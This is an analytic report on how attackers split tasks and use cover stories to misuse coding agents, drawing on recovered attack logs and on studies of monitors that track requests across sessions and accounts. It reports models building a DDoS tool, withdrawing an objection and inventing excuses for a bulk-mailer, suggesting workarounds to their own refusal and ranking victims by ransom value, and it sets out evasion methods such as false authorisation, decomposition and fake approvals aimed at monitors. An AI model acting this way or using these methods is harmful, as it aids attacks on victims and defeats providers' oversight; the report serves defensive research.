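He and colleagues found no matching rise in reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, and a developer's share did not rise after they started using AI. The merge rate fell by six points, though they treat this as essentially flat. These results might suggest that the company had been reviewing more than it needed to.

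He and his colleagues claim only that the evidence is against a sudden drop in quality, and say they can't rule out problems that appear more slowly. A merge rate is weak evidence of quality once reviewers have become more lenient, because lenient reviewers merge most changes anyway. A revert rate is better, since it depends on what happens after the merge, but it can hold steady while the number of reverts grows. Reverts per developer grew to about 1.4 times the earlier level, while all pull requests grew to 1.8 times. Developers can also repair a fault without undoing the change that caused it. Bug fixes per developer grew to 2.6 times the earlier level, but it would take more data to tell whether they repaired old faults or new ones. In one check, developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, but the check couldn't link a fix to the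 particular code it repaired.

Somebody also has to notice a fault before they can revert it, which is less likely when the fault is deliberate. People notice an ordinary bug when a feature stops working, but a planted vulnerability leaves the feature working, and fewer people now read the code where they might find it.

A company's revert rate would barely rise if hurried reviewers approved more malicious changes, even if the company later found and reverted every one. Suppose one change in 1,000 is malicious and hurried reviewers approve half of these instead of a quarter. The revert rate would then rise by only 0.025 percentage points, far too little to notice among the ordinary reverts.

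## What recovered logs show about real misuse

Attackers don't publish their requests to language models, but some leave logs of them behind. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run on the user's machine, send requests to a model elsewhere, and save a log of each session. A log can show the user's requests, the commands the agent ran, the model's written reasoning and whether anything was blocked. Investigators who obtain the logs and the files around them can see what an attacker asked for, what the model built and sometimes what happened to the victims. They can also compare requests to different companies' models, which no single provider can do.

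The most varied collection of logs comes from Talos, Cisco's threat research group, which published its analysis in August 2026. The attackers had exposed the logs online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*.

Talos found that many attackers claimed to own the system they wanted to attack. Others described the work as a security contest or a *bug bounty*, a scheme in which a company pays outsiders to report weaknesses. Some split risky work over several sessions and files. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks, but reports that most of these attackers got the models to comply.

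One Russian-speaking fraudster saved a claim of authorisation in the notes that the agent kept between sessions, so each new session began with the cover story already in place. This helps an attacker because a new session can lose the earlier requests, which might arouse suspicion, but keep the explanation for them.

### An objection that came after the tool

One user in the Talos logs wanted a program for *distributed denial-of-service* attacks, which flood a target with traffic from many machines until it stops responding. The user, who seemed to know little about programming, said it was for testing the protection on a home network. The model wrote the program after the user answered its question about the target.

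The user's later complaints and requests didn't fit that story. Bots were failing to connect, and the machines turned out to be Android televisions. The user seemed to control nearly 2,000 of them already. By the time the model began to object, it had already supplied the basic functions. It kept objecting, while the user insisted that the devices were their own virtual machines.

When the model first agreed, it had little evidence except the user's account, and people do test their own networks. The evidence against that account emerged during troubleshooting, which involved 2,000 televisions, far more than a home network contains. A more cautious first answer might have been a program that could send traffic only within the home network. That would have fully served the stated purpose, and a user with so little skill might not have been able to remove the restriction.

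Talos treats the case as a failure of the model's safeguards because the tool existed before the model resisted. But it also notes that the user had to keep persuading the model before it would repair anything. A late refusal can hinder someone who can't maintain the program alone, but it hardly hinders a competent programmer. The model behaved roughly as Wahed and colleagues recommend, except that it stopped too late.

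### An objection withdrawn after one claim

In another case, a man running a bulk-mail operation wanted to know which of tens of millions of old email addresses still worked. His system sent real messages to the addresses, presented as routine updates from a website, and recorded which messages arrived and which people opened.

The operator asked the model whether this was legal, and its first answer was good. It distinguished between a company cleaning its own subscriber list and one writing to strangers. It pointed out that some of the addresses belonged to another firm's customers, and that an "account update" implied a relationship that might not exist. It called the plan "phishing-adjacent", meaning close to sending messages that pose as something trustworthy. When the operator raised a legal argument, the model conceded part of it but kept its main objection.

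The operator then claimed that the addresses came from the past membership of his own site. The model reversed its assessment and described the messages as accurate. It dismissed the evidence against him, suggesting that the other companies' names on the data files were only internal labels. The operator had never said this, and elsewhere in the logs he described the files as separate outside audiences, one of them 20 million shoppers.

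So the model could inspect evidence about the data, and had used it correctly a few messages earlier. Like some of the detectors Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested, the model came to treat an untrusted claim as fact, but it also invented an explanation to support the claim.

Talos checked the claim against public sources and found posts from 2009 to 2011 that describe the site asking new members for their email passwords, then sending invitations to the people in their address books. So even if every address was in the site's old database, some of the people they belonged to may never have joined. The claim was about where the list came from, but the model's decision should have depended on whether these people had agreed to receive mail. After the reversal, Gmail was more of an obstacle to the operation than the model was, because it began to limit the messages when they failed a technical check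 of the sender's identity.

### A campaign divided among a dozen agents

Talos also recovered Hephaestus, a toolkit that could take an attack from the first scan of a target to lasting access with no human action in between. Its operators used it for several months and broke into a number of organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia. They divided the work among more than a dozen specialised agents, with 15 sets of written instructions that each covered one stage, and no agent was given the whole aim. The instructions also used neutral verbs in place of openly hostile ones. Talos found little or no sign that any model objected.

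Talos calls this division the core of how Hephaestus evaded safeguards. The logs are consistent with that, but they don't show whether the same agents would have refused if given the whole aim, because nobody tried it. The neutral wording alone may have been enough to avoid refusals, or the setting may have been, since Kumar and Maple's models complied much more readily inside a coding workflow.

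Programmers also divide work among agents because small tasks are easier to do well and can run at the same time. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes Chinese-speaking operators who used a lead AI agent to divide reconnaissance and the work after a break-in among many subagents. An agent that divides the work must know more of the plan than the agents it instructs, so attackers who leave the dividing to a model can't be doing it only to hide the plan from models.

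Hephaestus also shows that splitting a campaign among agents leaves a record of the whole plan. Talos could describe the campaign because the instructions for every stage were files on one system. A provider doesn't have those files, so it would have to reconstruct the plan from the requests, if it could link them.

### Models that asked for proof

The models in the Talos logs did not always accept users' claims without proof. When an inexperienced user asked for a security test of a company, the model replied that testing without permission was illegal and asked for the bounty programme's web address or a written agreement on what the tests could cover. In another exchange, the model agreed to confirm weaknesses by reading data but refused to create, change or delete anything on a live system, whether or not there was a bounty programme. This limit is more reliable than asking for proof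 of permission because it doesn't depend on the user telling the truth.

Models applied such standards unevenly. Sometimes they complied after the user simply repeated that the work was for a bug bounty, and Talos says this worked even for a request to plant a backdoor.

The same inconsistency appears across 64 sessions from a Portuguese-speaking tester, apparently in Brazil. The model would not run a particular attack on a live website without written authorisation, but in other conversations, password attacks followed a few words claiming ownership. Test spreadsheets and a report in a security company's name suggest that the tester was a real consultant. But the tester also acknowledged that a certain server did not belong to the application under test, and later had the model try passwords on it. The model could have noticed this without knowing who the tester was, by comparing the new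 target with what the tester had said before.

Another user, who wrote in Chinese, described the work as a security contest throughout two sessions. The targets included live surveillance-camera services, and the agent obtained real recordings, some almost a day long. Contest organisers normally provide systems built for the purpose, so these targets were evidence that the work was not a contest. The agent took more than 4,200 actions over the two sessions, so it had many chances to see what it was connecting to.

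Talos also found someone who appeared to be a genuine bug-bounty researcher. This person had given the agent a file listing which systems were open to testing and which were off limits, the kinds of weakness the programme excluded, and the payment for each severity level. The agent helped without objection and produced more than 40 findings, each with evidence and a draft report.

Nothing in Talos's account suggests that the model verified the file, so it may have accepted it as readily as it accepted the claims in the other cases and happened to be right. But the file's claims were precise enough to test, unlike a statement such as "I own this server". A system is either on the list or not, and a request that goes outside the list contradicts the user's own account.

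A file like this is easy to forge, and even a real bounty doesn't prove good intentions. One extortionist in Anthropic's September 2026 report claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had broken into and extorted. Talos admits that it often can't tell whether someone is working for a client or has invented one to get past the model. Investigators with the complete logs and weeks to read them were unsure, so we can't reasonably expect a model to be sure within one exchange.

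### Fourteen companies and ten blocks

The Talos cases come from many attackers, but OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* (June 2026) followed a single attacker at greater length. He had installed his agents on a server he had broken into, and the server's owner copied his working directory before cleaning up. The directory held more than 1,000 sessions and evidence of break-ins at at least 14 companies.

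The attacker presented his requests as an authorised *red team* exercise, in which an organisation pays people to attack it as a test. Across all those sessions, OALABS counted nine policy blocks from Claude Opus 4.5 and one from OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex. After a block, he reworded the request and stressed his authorisation.

Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that most of the blocks came late, when the attacker asked how to make money from the stolen data. The models' replies often included the objection that an honest test was unlikely to involve this. His cover story gave a reason for breaking into a company's systems, but not for selling what was found there.

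The models were right, but by that stage he already had the data, so a block could only prevent further harm from extortion or sale. He eventually got past the blocks and obtained a list of strategies that included extortion. In one session, Claude ranked the victims by estimated ransom value after he described the question as security research. The logs don't show that he made any money.

The share of harmful requests that met resistance could be well above 1%, even though OALABS found only ten blocks in 1,000 sessions. It counted recorded policy violations, and a model can also decline or argue in an ordinary reply. Some of the sessions were also harmless, such as one in which the attacker asked Claude to edit his résumé. Others may not have been his. He was using a copy of Claude Code stolen from a web developer, whose earlier sessions on ordinary projects were still in the directory.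 OALABS gives "more than 1,000" both as the number of sessions it collected and as the number of attacker sessions, so the count may include the developer's work. Whatever the rate, the resistance was not enough to prevent the breach of 14 companies.

The stolen copy also makes the account's history misleading. Anyone who checked it would have found months of website design. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a French-speaking hacktivist who used stolen access keys and mixed their own requests with those of the keys' owners. Any check that relies on an account's history has to allow for an honest user and a dishonest one sharing the account.

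The OALABS editor argues against making models refuse more, partly because Claude blocked some of his team's work on a tool for analysing these logs. He doubts that even people can reliably tell a red team from a criminal. That is a fair point about scanning and breaking in, where red teams and criminals do the same things, but it is much weaker at the stage where most of the blocks occurred, because an honest tester has little use for a plan to sell a client's data.

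Another problem with counting refusals is that the count includes cases where the agent refuses a request but then helps the user get round the refusal. One such case appears in a separate set of 200 Gemini session logs. According to The Hacker News, researchers at the security company Trend Micro found that a Russian-speaking attacker had posed as an authorised tester and used the agent to control eight computers at a dental clinic. The agent refused to build a self-spreading program, calling it "crossing the line", but then suggested ways for him to get round the limitation by hand.

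### What Claude knew in the GTG-1002 campaign

The espionage campaign described in the introduction, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, is the best-known real case of splitting. The evidence is different because Anthropic relied on what it could see of the attackers' use of Claude, not on files left on their machines. Anthropic's full report adds that the attackers built a framework to assign the small tasks to separate instances of Claude, and that Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions.

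Anthropic states that Claude performed these tasks without access to the broader malicious context, but other passages in its report suggest that Claude had quite a lot of context. Claude kept track of operations over several days and wrote files that recorded the stolen passwords and the full progress of an attack. At one technology company, it searched the stolen data for proprietary information and sorted what it found by intelligence value.

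The main information Claude lacked was that the targets had not consented. The attackers hid this by falsely claiming to work for legitimate security firms; splitting the work would not have hidden it. By Anthropic's account, "the key was role-play", so the cover story may have mattered more than the splitting for which the case is often cited. Sorting data by its value to a spy also fits badly with a defensive test, as does selling data, but Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude objected at that point.

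Anthropic reports that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. This fits a later comparison by three of its staff, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), who sorted the activity of 832 banned accounts using a standard catalogue of attack techniques in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of accounts they rated medium risk, and some low-risk accounts used more. They still gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100, which they attribute to how the attackers chained the steps together. Anthropic devised the score, so it records its analysts' judgement and is not independent confirmation. But the technique count does show that a list of the parts would not have singled out this campaign.

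Anthropic estimates, from the speed, volume and pattern of the requests, that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. This is the most quoted figure from the case, but it leaves out anything the attackers did by hand or with another company's model, because Anthropic could see only the work that went through Claude. Claude's real share may therefore have been lower. Some of its work was also worthless, including passwords that did not work and public information presented as important discoveries.

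Outsiders can do little to check this, because the report names no victims and includes no logs or technical traces. AI CERTs, a company that offers AI certifications, mentions researchers who urge caution because of the lack of much independent validation. The recovered logs are easier to check, at least in principle, because their owners could show them to other investigators.

### Careless attackers and missing failures

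Recovered logs come from people who made mistakes. The OALABS attacker kept his records on somebody else's server, and the résumé he asked Claude to edit contained his full name. More careful attackers are probably missing from these logs, and they may split their work more skilfully. Talos reports that it saw no sophisticated encoding, which shows that many careless attackers didn't need it, but others may still use it.

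Provider records have a different gap, because they cover only the misuse that the provider caught. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had caught, chosen because they had enough detail to classify. Anthropic also warns that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse". A provider could learn something about what it misses by checking what share of the accounts in recovered logs it had already flagged, and it could publish the result. That result would apply only to careless attackers, but no figure exists at present.

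Failed attempts are even harder to count. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model, and 900 give up after it refuses while 100 get what they want. Those who succeed go on to run servers and attack companies, which attracts investigators, so investigators might recover 10% of their logs but only 1% of the logs from people who gave up. They would then have 10 logs of successful misuse and 9 of failed attempts. The model would appear to fail more than half the time, even though it stopped 90% of the people who tried to misuse it.

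These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be much better or much worse. But they illustrate why we can infer little about how often persuasion works from Talos's statement that most of its attackers persuaded the models. Talos calls its collection significant but doesn't say how many attackers it covers.

Recovered files don't always show how an attacker used AI. Talos obtained the tools and instruction files of a French-speaking attacker who seems to have collected data from 54 systems, but it recovered no conversations, so nobody can say whether the model resisted any requests. In a secret cryptocurrency mining case, Talos recovered conversations from the attacker's servers but found nothing in them that directly tied the AI to the mining tools. Talos acknowledges this openly, which is a reason to trust its other accounts more.

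The organisations that publish these cases also have interests. Cisco sells security products, so it stands to benefit when Nick Biasini of Talos tells Axios "Don't trust model guardrails" and urges companies to build their own protections. Anthropic's reports advertise the power of its models and the vigilance of its staff, although Anthropic also admits in them that attackers got past its safeguards. The OALABS editor openly acknowledges that refusals obstruct work in his profession. These interests are more likely to affect which cases are published, and how the publishers explain them, than whether the events took place. The order of events in a log is therefore better evidence than a publisher's statement about why the attack worked.

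OALABS also notes that its attacker used older models, at least a generation behind the best available. Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, which have additional safeguards, but a provider can report only the misuse it detects.

### Was it the splitting or the story?

Hardly any of these cases involves splitting alone. GTG-1002 combined it with a claim to be a security firm. The OALABS attacker spread his work over many sessions and also claimed authorisation. Hephaestus comes closest to splitting without a cover story, but its neutral wording partly served as one.

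The evidence about cover stories is somewhat better because of the bulk-mail case. The model objected to the plan, then approved it after the operator made his claim about his old members, although the plan and data files were the same. This was a single, uncontrolled conversation, and the operator had already been arguing for a while, but no other cause for the change seems likely. No log described here allows a similar before-and-after comparison for splitting.

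Investigators who hold such logs could make that comparison by replaying an attacker's requests to the same model in an isolated environment, once unchanged, once without the claim of permission, and once with the separate sessions joined into one. If joining the sessions made the model refuse and removing the claim did not, splitting would have been the main reason the model complied. Investigators would have to do this while the provider still offers the model, which may not be much longer for models in logs from early 2026.

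## Tests of monitors that read the whole sequence of requests

A sequence monitor, the most direct defense against splitting, keeps a record of earlier requests and usually of the model's answers. When a new request arrives, the monitor adds it to the record and scores how suspicious the whole record is, for example from 1 to 10. If the score is below a chosen threshold, the model answers; otherwise, the service stops the work or passes the record to a person.

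Suppose somebody asks for the address-book program from the introduction in four requests.

| Request | Honest programs with the same record so far | What the requester lacks if the monitor stops here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the user's contacts | Mail merge, birthday reminders and many others | The whole program |
| 2. Pack data into a file | Export and backup tools | Packing, upload and start-up code |
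| 3. Send the file to a web address | Online backup | Upload and start-up code |
| 4. Do all this at every start, without notice | Few, such as backup software that an employer installs | Start-up code |

The first two requests don't justify action. At the third, the record shows a path from the contacts to the network, but every online backup service needs the same path. The fourth request is much stronger evidence, but by then the requester has all three functions and lacks only a few lines, which a competent programmer can write without help. A threshold low enough to stop the thief at the third request would also stop everyone who is building an online backup, while a higher one would spare those people but let the thief get nearly all of the code.

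### Flagging the harm in time

In 2025, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed lightweight sequential monitors and published DecomposedHarm, a set of harmful tasks split into harmless-looking requests. Pramod and colleagues report that mixing random harmless requests into these sequences made the harm harder to recognise. They also object to the scoring, which credits a monitor for any flag at or before the request that makes the harmful aim achievable, so a monitor that flagged every harmful sequence at its first message would get full marks.

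Pramod and colleagues therefore built a stricter test from the same data, with 582 harmful sequences and 583 harmless ones. The harmful sequences have 3 to 13 requests, typically 7. The language model Gemma 4 played the agent and simulated its tools. Another 582 sequences have harmless requests scattered among the harmful ones.

Each harmful sequence has a *harm window*, which opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall aim. In the running example, the agent commits at message 25 to sending a fraudulent email, and it mails the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. The monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls between those two messages.

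The table gives results for five monitors, all running on Gemma 4 and allowed to flag at most 10% of harmless sequences.

| What the monitor judges | Harmful sequences flagged at any point | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, for its aim | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 94% | 43% |
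| Quotations that another model call picked from the conversation | 93% | 50% |
| The user's requests and tool results so far, with a prompt from Chen and colleagues | 94% | 14% |

Memory raised detection from 78% to about 95%. A rate of 78% is high for a monitor with no memory, which suggests that many of the agent's actions in this test look harmful by themselves, as a fraudulent email does. A monitor without memory would probably do worse on a program split into ordinary functions, so memory might help more there.

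The scoring makes the monitors' timing look worse than it was. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. The monitor that judged the whole conversation for its aim often flagged the user's request just before the agent acted on it. It received no credit for this, although a provider would want to stop the work at that point. When Pramod and colleagues adjusted for this, the monitor did about as well as the one that judged the agent's actions. Other early flags are harder to defend, because they came at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Of 21 such flags that the researchers inspected, one came when the conversation had so far contained nothing harmful.

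A provider should still expect worse timing than the table shows, because the researchers chose the best threshold after seeing the results. With thresholds fixed beforehand, the share of well-timed flags fell by about 12 percentage points on average. The start of the window is also partly a matter of opinion. A language model labelled it, and when two models labelled the same 40 sequences, they chose the same message in only 67.5% of them.

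In one set of tests, the agent declined at the first harmful step, but monitors that judged its actions still mistakenly flagged between 28% and 48% of these conversations on most models. A provider may want to know who asked for something harmful, but stopping the work at that point prevents no harm because the agent has already refused.

A monitor may need to keep a running judgement of the requests as well as see more of them. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hills, Caspary and Stickland in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over several pull requests. Monitors that were only given more of the history missed the task, and only a monitor that tracked how suspicion built up caught it. The dishonest tickets in MOSAIC-Bench pose a similar problem, although there the deception comes from whoever wrote the tickets rather than from the agent.

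### Reading the answer together with the question

Few services could tolerate interrupting one in ten harmless conversations. Anthropic's classifiers for weapons questions flag far fewer, but they check each conversation separately.

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether the exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt, is harder to get past than the separate classifiers it replaced. They paid people to try to get answers to eight weapons questions past each design. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single method got answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Attackers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier.

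The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than the older pair. In the final system, a *linear probe* screens the traffic first and passed on only about 5.5% of it. The probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers that the model computes internally as it writes and converts it into a probability of harm. Because the model has already computed those numbers, the probe adds very little computation.

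Using the probe involves the same trade-off between acting early and being sure. Two exchanges can begin with the same harmless sentences, but one can go on to discuss a weapon and the other homework. The training data label each exchange as a whole, so ordinary training would push the probe to give the shared beginning a 50% chance of harm. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave most weight to the places where the probe's scores were highest, and averaged its scores over 16 *tokens* (short pieces of text). The probe can then give the beginning a low score and raise it when the harm appears.

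In an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system. No attacker found a universal method, meaning one that got the system to answer all eight questions at that level of detail. On a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. Anthropic says the system adds about 1% to the computing needed for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, compared with 23.7% for the system it published in 2025.

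The saving in computing is clearer than the gain in security. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced three or four vulnerabilities, so finding only one could be luck. Outside experts also found universal methods against an intermediate version, with substantial effort and automated tools. The older design, as rebuilt for this study, had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, already below the 0.38% of the 2025 system with which the new rate is often compared. Most of the improvement on the 2025 system therefore came from something other than reading questions and answers together.

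These results may not carry over to harmful programs. Few people have an honest reason to ask for detailed instructions on making a nerve agent, while thousands ask for upload functions every day, so a classifier for code would see many more harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. Disguising a question about weapons can also make the answers worse. In tests on difficult science questions, one disguise of this kind reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32%, and another reduced it to 49%. Someone who splits a program can ask for each function in plain words, so the answers need not get worse.

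### Remembering what one user has asked

A requester who starts a new conversation for each function leaves an exchange classifier with nothing to connect. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested monitors that follow a user across conversations. They first asked how much harmless-looking answers help an attacker, and defined the gain as

Δ = r(attack) − r(weak),

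where r(attack) is the share of harmful tasks that the attacker completes with help from a strong, guarded model, and r(weak) is the share that a weak model without safeguards completes alone.

This works only with tasks that the weak model can't do, that guarded models refuse, and that a strong model could do if it didn't refuse. Most existing tests failed one of these conditions. Brown and colleagues generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept 50 multiple-choice questions on biology, along with some on cybersecurity.

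On the biology questions, GPT-5 gave the right answer 1.3% of the time when asked directly, because it almost always refused. When a weak model split the questions, sent GPT-5 the parts and combined the answers, the result was right 50.6% of the time. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 3.0% and 46.0%. The fair baseline is the weak model alone, which did about as well as guessing, so the gain is smaller than these pairs suggest. Still, the gain seems to come from the strong model's knowledge. On questions the strong model would answer directly, splitting gave worse results than asking directly.

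The benchmark has only fifty questions, and Brown and colleagues treated an answer as correct when several strong models agreed on it. Choosing an answer from a list is also much easier than carrying out a harmful plan. The benchmark measures help with knowledge, so its results may not apply to programs that somebody has to assemble and run.

The study compares detectors by *AUC*, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. Llama Guard 3, a small open classifier, scored 0.60 on single parts of split questions and 0.71 on undisguised attempts to get round refusals. Training it on examples of each kind raised the scores to 0.76 and 0.89.

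Brown and colleagues then simulated users with 10 to 400 requests each. On a long project, a monitor that reads only the latest requests can miss harmful ones made earlier. So they kept each user's 30 requests with the highest suspicion scores, however old, and had a language model judge them together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With the specially trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, which suggests that a stored history helps little if the model can't reason about it.

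When attackers mixed in many harmless requests, false positives still rose considerably with every judge. One likely reason is that an honest user with a long history also has 30 requests that look worse than the rest. Someone who has asked 400 programming questions has probably asked about passwords, uploads and hidden windows at some point.

A monitor that keeps only the most suspicious requests can also miss an attack that is split well. Requests to read contacts and pack files would score low, so the monitor might discard both long before the request for an upload function arrived. *Magnet* (2026) proposes recording what a user has already got the model to produce, regardless of each request's apparent purpose. For the address book, the record would hold "reads contacts" and "packs files", and the upload function would complete the path. This method resembles the function summaries in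 taint analysis, and it would also flag the honest backup developer.

### Summaries of summaries

Shortening a long history can also make it fit in a model's limited context window. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built when it let Claude operate a computer's mouse and keyboard. A single request to click a button on a website doesn't show whether the click is part of a routine test of the site or part of a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with false clicks.

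In the first stage, a model summarizes each exchange, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred tokens. The summary records what the user seemed to want and what happened as a result. In the second stage, a model reads hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report gives a level of harm and cites typical exchanges. A human reviewer reads the report, then checks the cited exchanges and a random sample of others before anyone acts against the account.

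Anthropic's staff compared summaries with the original exchanges and judged 96% of them accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether harm had occurred. The system also flagged attempts to buy components for explosives, although its instructions had not specifically mentioned them. This is an advantage over a classifier that looks only for listed harms. Excluding known testers' activity, the worst behaviour the system found was a small amount of advertising spam.

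We can learn little about split programs from that result, since neither the tests nor the real traffic seem to have contained many. A summary might also lose the detail that matters. For example, "The user asked for help with a file upload" is accurate and complete enough for most purposes, but it omits that the upload runs without showing a window. *Magnet* found a related weakness in simpler ways of compressing a history: irrelevant content could crowd out the signal.

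The reports also arrive after the model has answered, so they lead to warnings and bans rather than blocked answers. That may be soon enough for a click farm, which does its damage over weeks, but someone who needs only four functions from the model may have finished by then.

### Linking different accounts

The monitors that follow a user rely on the user keeping one account. That assumption failed in OpenAI's ScopeCreep case, where a malware author used each account for a single conversation. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tried to link requests by their content instead.

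Their monitor first scores how suspicious each new transcript is by itself. It then converts the transcript into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, compares this with the centre of each existing group of transcripts, and adds the transcript to the nearest group or starts a new one. If the transcript is suspicious, or its group has collected enough moderately suspicious ones from other sessions, a language model reads the worst transcripts in the group together and decides whether to refuse the request. Comparing a request with a limited number of groups is much faster than comparing it with every earlier transcript, and about 99% of traffic had no noticeable extra delay.

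Brown and colleagues mixed attacks on security exercises into ordinary traffic from coding agents and web assistants. A model outside the monitored service divided each task, so the monitor received only the parts.

| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One transcript at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Linked transcripts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
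| 100 | One transcript at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Linked transcripts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Monitors that read one transcript at a time caught more than half of the attacks, so these figures don't support the paper's strong claim that such monitors are "structurally blind" to them. An attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, which means an attack with many parts gives even a monitor without memory many chances to catch it. Linking added between 6 and 12 points and stopped attacks about 30% sooner.

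A real service has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Brown and colleagues found that the advantage of linking narrows as harmless traffic grows. False alarms also become a bigger problem. In a stream with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1.47% would wrongly refuse about 400 of the harmless ones. If attacks were rarer, nearly every refusal would be a mistake, for the same reason as in code review.

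Two other papers link requests by content. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) retrieves the earlier requests most similar to a new one and gives them to the model that judges the new request. *TwinGate* (2026) works on traffic that a provider can't trace to users, and reports much better results than earlier defences, including against attackers who adapt.

### Attackers who study the monitor

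Pramod and colleagues say that good results on their own benchmark don't show that a monitor is robust against a deliberate adversary. Brown and colleagues tested robustness more directly by having six people attack successive versions of the monitor over two months. The attackers had access to the monitor's suspicion scores and groupings, and made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user names.

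They found two main faults. Changes in vocabulary could spread one attack across several groups, so that no group contained enough evidence. Ambiguous old transcripts could also stay in a group's memory too long and cause false alarms. To address both faults, Brown and colleagues changed the design to compare each request with several related groups and remove duplicates before ranking the evidence.

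Some testers aimed cover stories at the monitor itself by putting fake approvals and fake classifier results in the text it would read. The monitor caught 528 of these 644 sessions, or 82%. It also caught all 29 sessions in which testers split a task within one conversation. It helped against ordinary attempts to talk a model out of refusing as well, because people who fail once tend to try variations under other names, and the variations end up in the same group.

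The monitor kept changing while the testers worked, so a provider can't infer from these catch rates how the final version would do against a new team. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor "does not solve distributed misuse", and that someone who puts enough effort into disguise can still get part of a task done.

### When nothing connects the requests

A monitor can link requests by their content only if the parts of an attack resemble each other more than they resemble honest work. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when they don't.

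Suppose three new accounts each ask for one function of the office program. They could belong to three strangers with honest projects, or to one thief who will combine the functions. If the requests, times and account details are the same in both cases, any monitor will treat them the same way, so it can't block the thief without also blocking the strangers. More computing or a better model would not help, because the provider's records don't show who receives the answers.

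Sun and colleagues also calculated the cost of blocking anyway. The defender needs to withhold only one part of each harmful task, and should choose the part that the fewest honest people ask for. Let D be the number of honest requests the defender would have to block to stop every task, and B the number it is willing to block. If nothing distinguishes the attacker's requests from honest ones, and the attacker tries each part once, the lowest success rate that the defender can guarantee across all tasks is

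max(0, 1 − B/D).

The paper's data contain 91 harmful programming tasks and 11,393 honest requests for the same pieces of code. Stopping every task means blocking 1,998 of those honest requests (D), or 17.5%. If a defender may block only 1% of them, about 114, attacks would still succeed about 94% of the time.

Whether 17.5% is too much depends on how common honest requests for these pieces are. If they make up one in 100 honest requests, blocking 17.5% of them would affect fewer than two in every 1,000. A provider might accept that to prevent something serious. The best part to withhold is one that is rarely requested. In the office program that would be the silent upload at every start, but this is also the part that the requester can most easily write without help.

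Monitoring works better if honest developers keep returning under accounts that the provider recognises, because the provider can then be stricter with newcomers. Sun and colleagues show that this advantage disappears if attackers can keep trying after a refusal. They tested ten policies, including versions of TwinGate and of the clustering approach. None stopped the attacks while blocking at most 1% of the honest requests for the same code and at most 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

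TwinGate's better results elsewhere don't necessarily contradict this. Sun and colleagues removed every clue to which requests belonged to the attacker, including clues of wording, and tested on honest requests for exactly the same code. The proof describes what a provider can guarantee against an attacker who leaves no trace. Most real attackers probably leave some. OpenAI found the ScopeCreep accounts, and the attackers in the recovered logs left far more clues than similar wording.

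### Privacy and other companies' models

Sun and colleagues conclude that an effective defence needs more than the requests themselves, such as reliable identity checks, a fee for opening new accounts, or control over how people use the answers. Each of these burdens honest users. An identity check excludes people without suitable documents and removes the anonymity that some have good reason to want, and a fee is harder on a student than on a criminal group.

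Monitoring across requests also reduces customers' privacy, because a monitor can't connect requests that the provider has deleted. If a provider kept requests for 30 days, someone who waited 31 days between asking for one function and the next would have no earlier request on record. The provider could keep only suspicion scores or short summaries for longer, which would reveal less about its customers. But a score would not show that a low-scoring request in March was for an upload function, which might complete a harmful program in May. Sumers and colleagues apply the same access rules to summaries as to the original text, which limits who can read them but doesn't reduce how much information the company keeps.

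A flag also does not have to lead straight to a ban. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a combination of automated detection and human review. Human review protects honest users from some of the monitor's mistakes, but it means a stranger reads their work. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and consider interrupting harmless work an ethical drawback.

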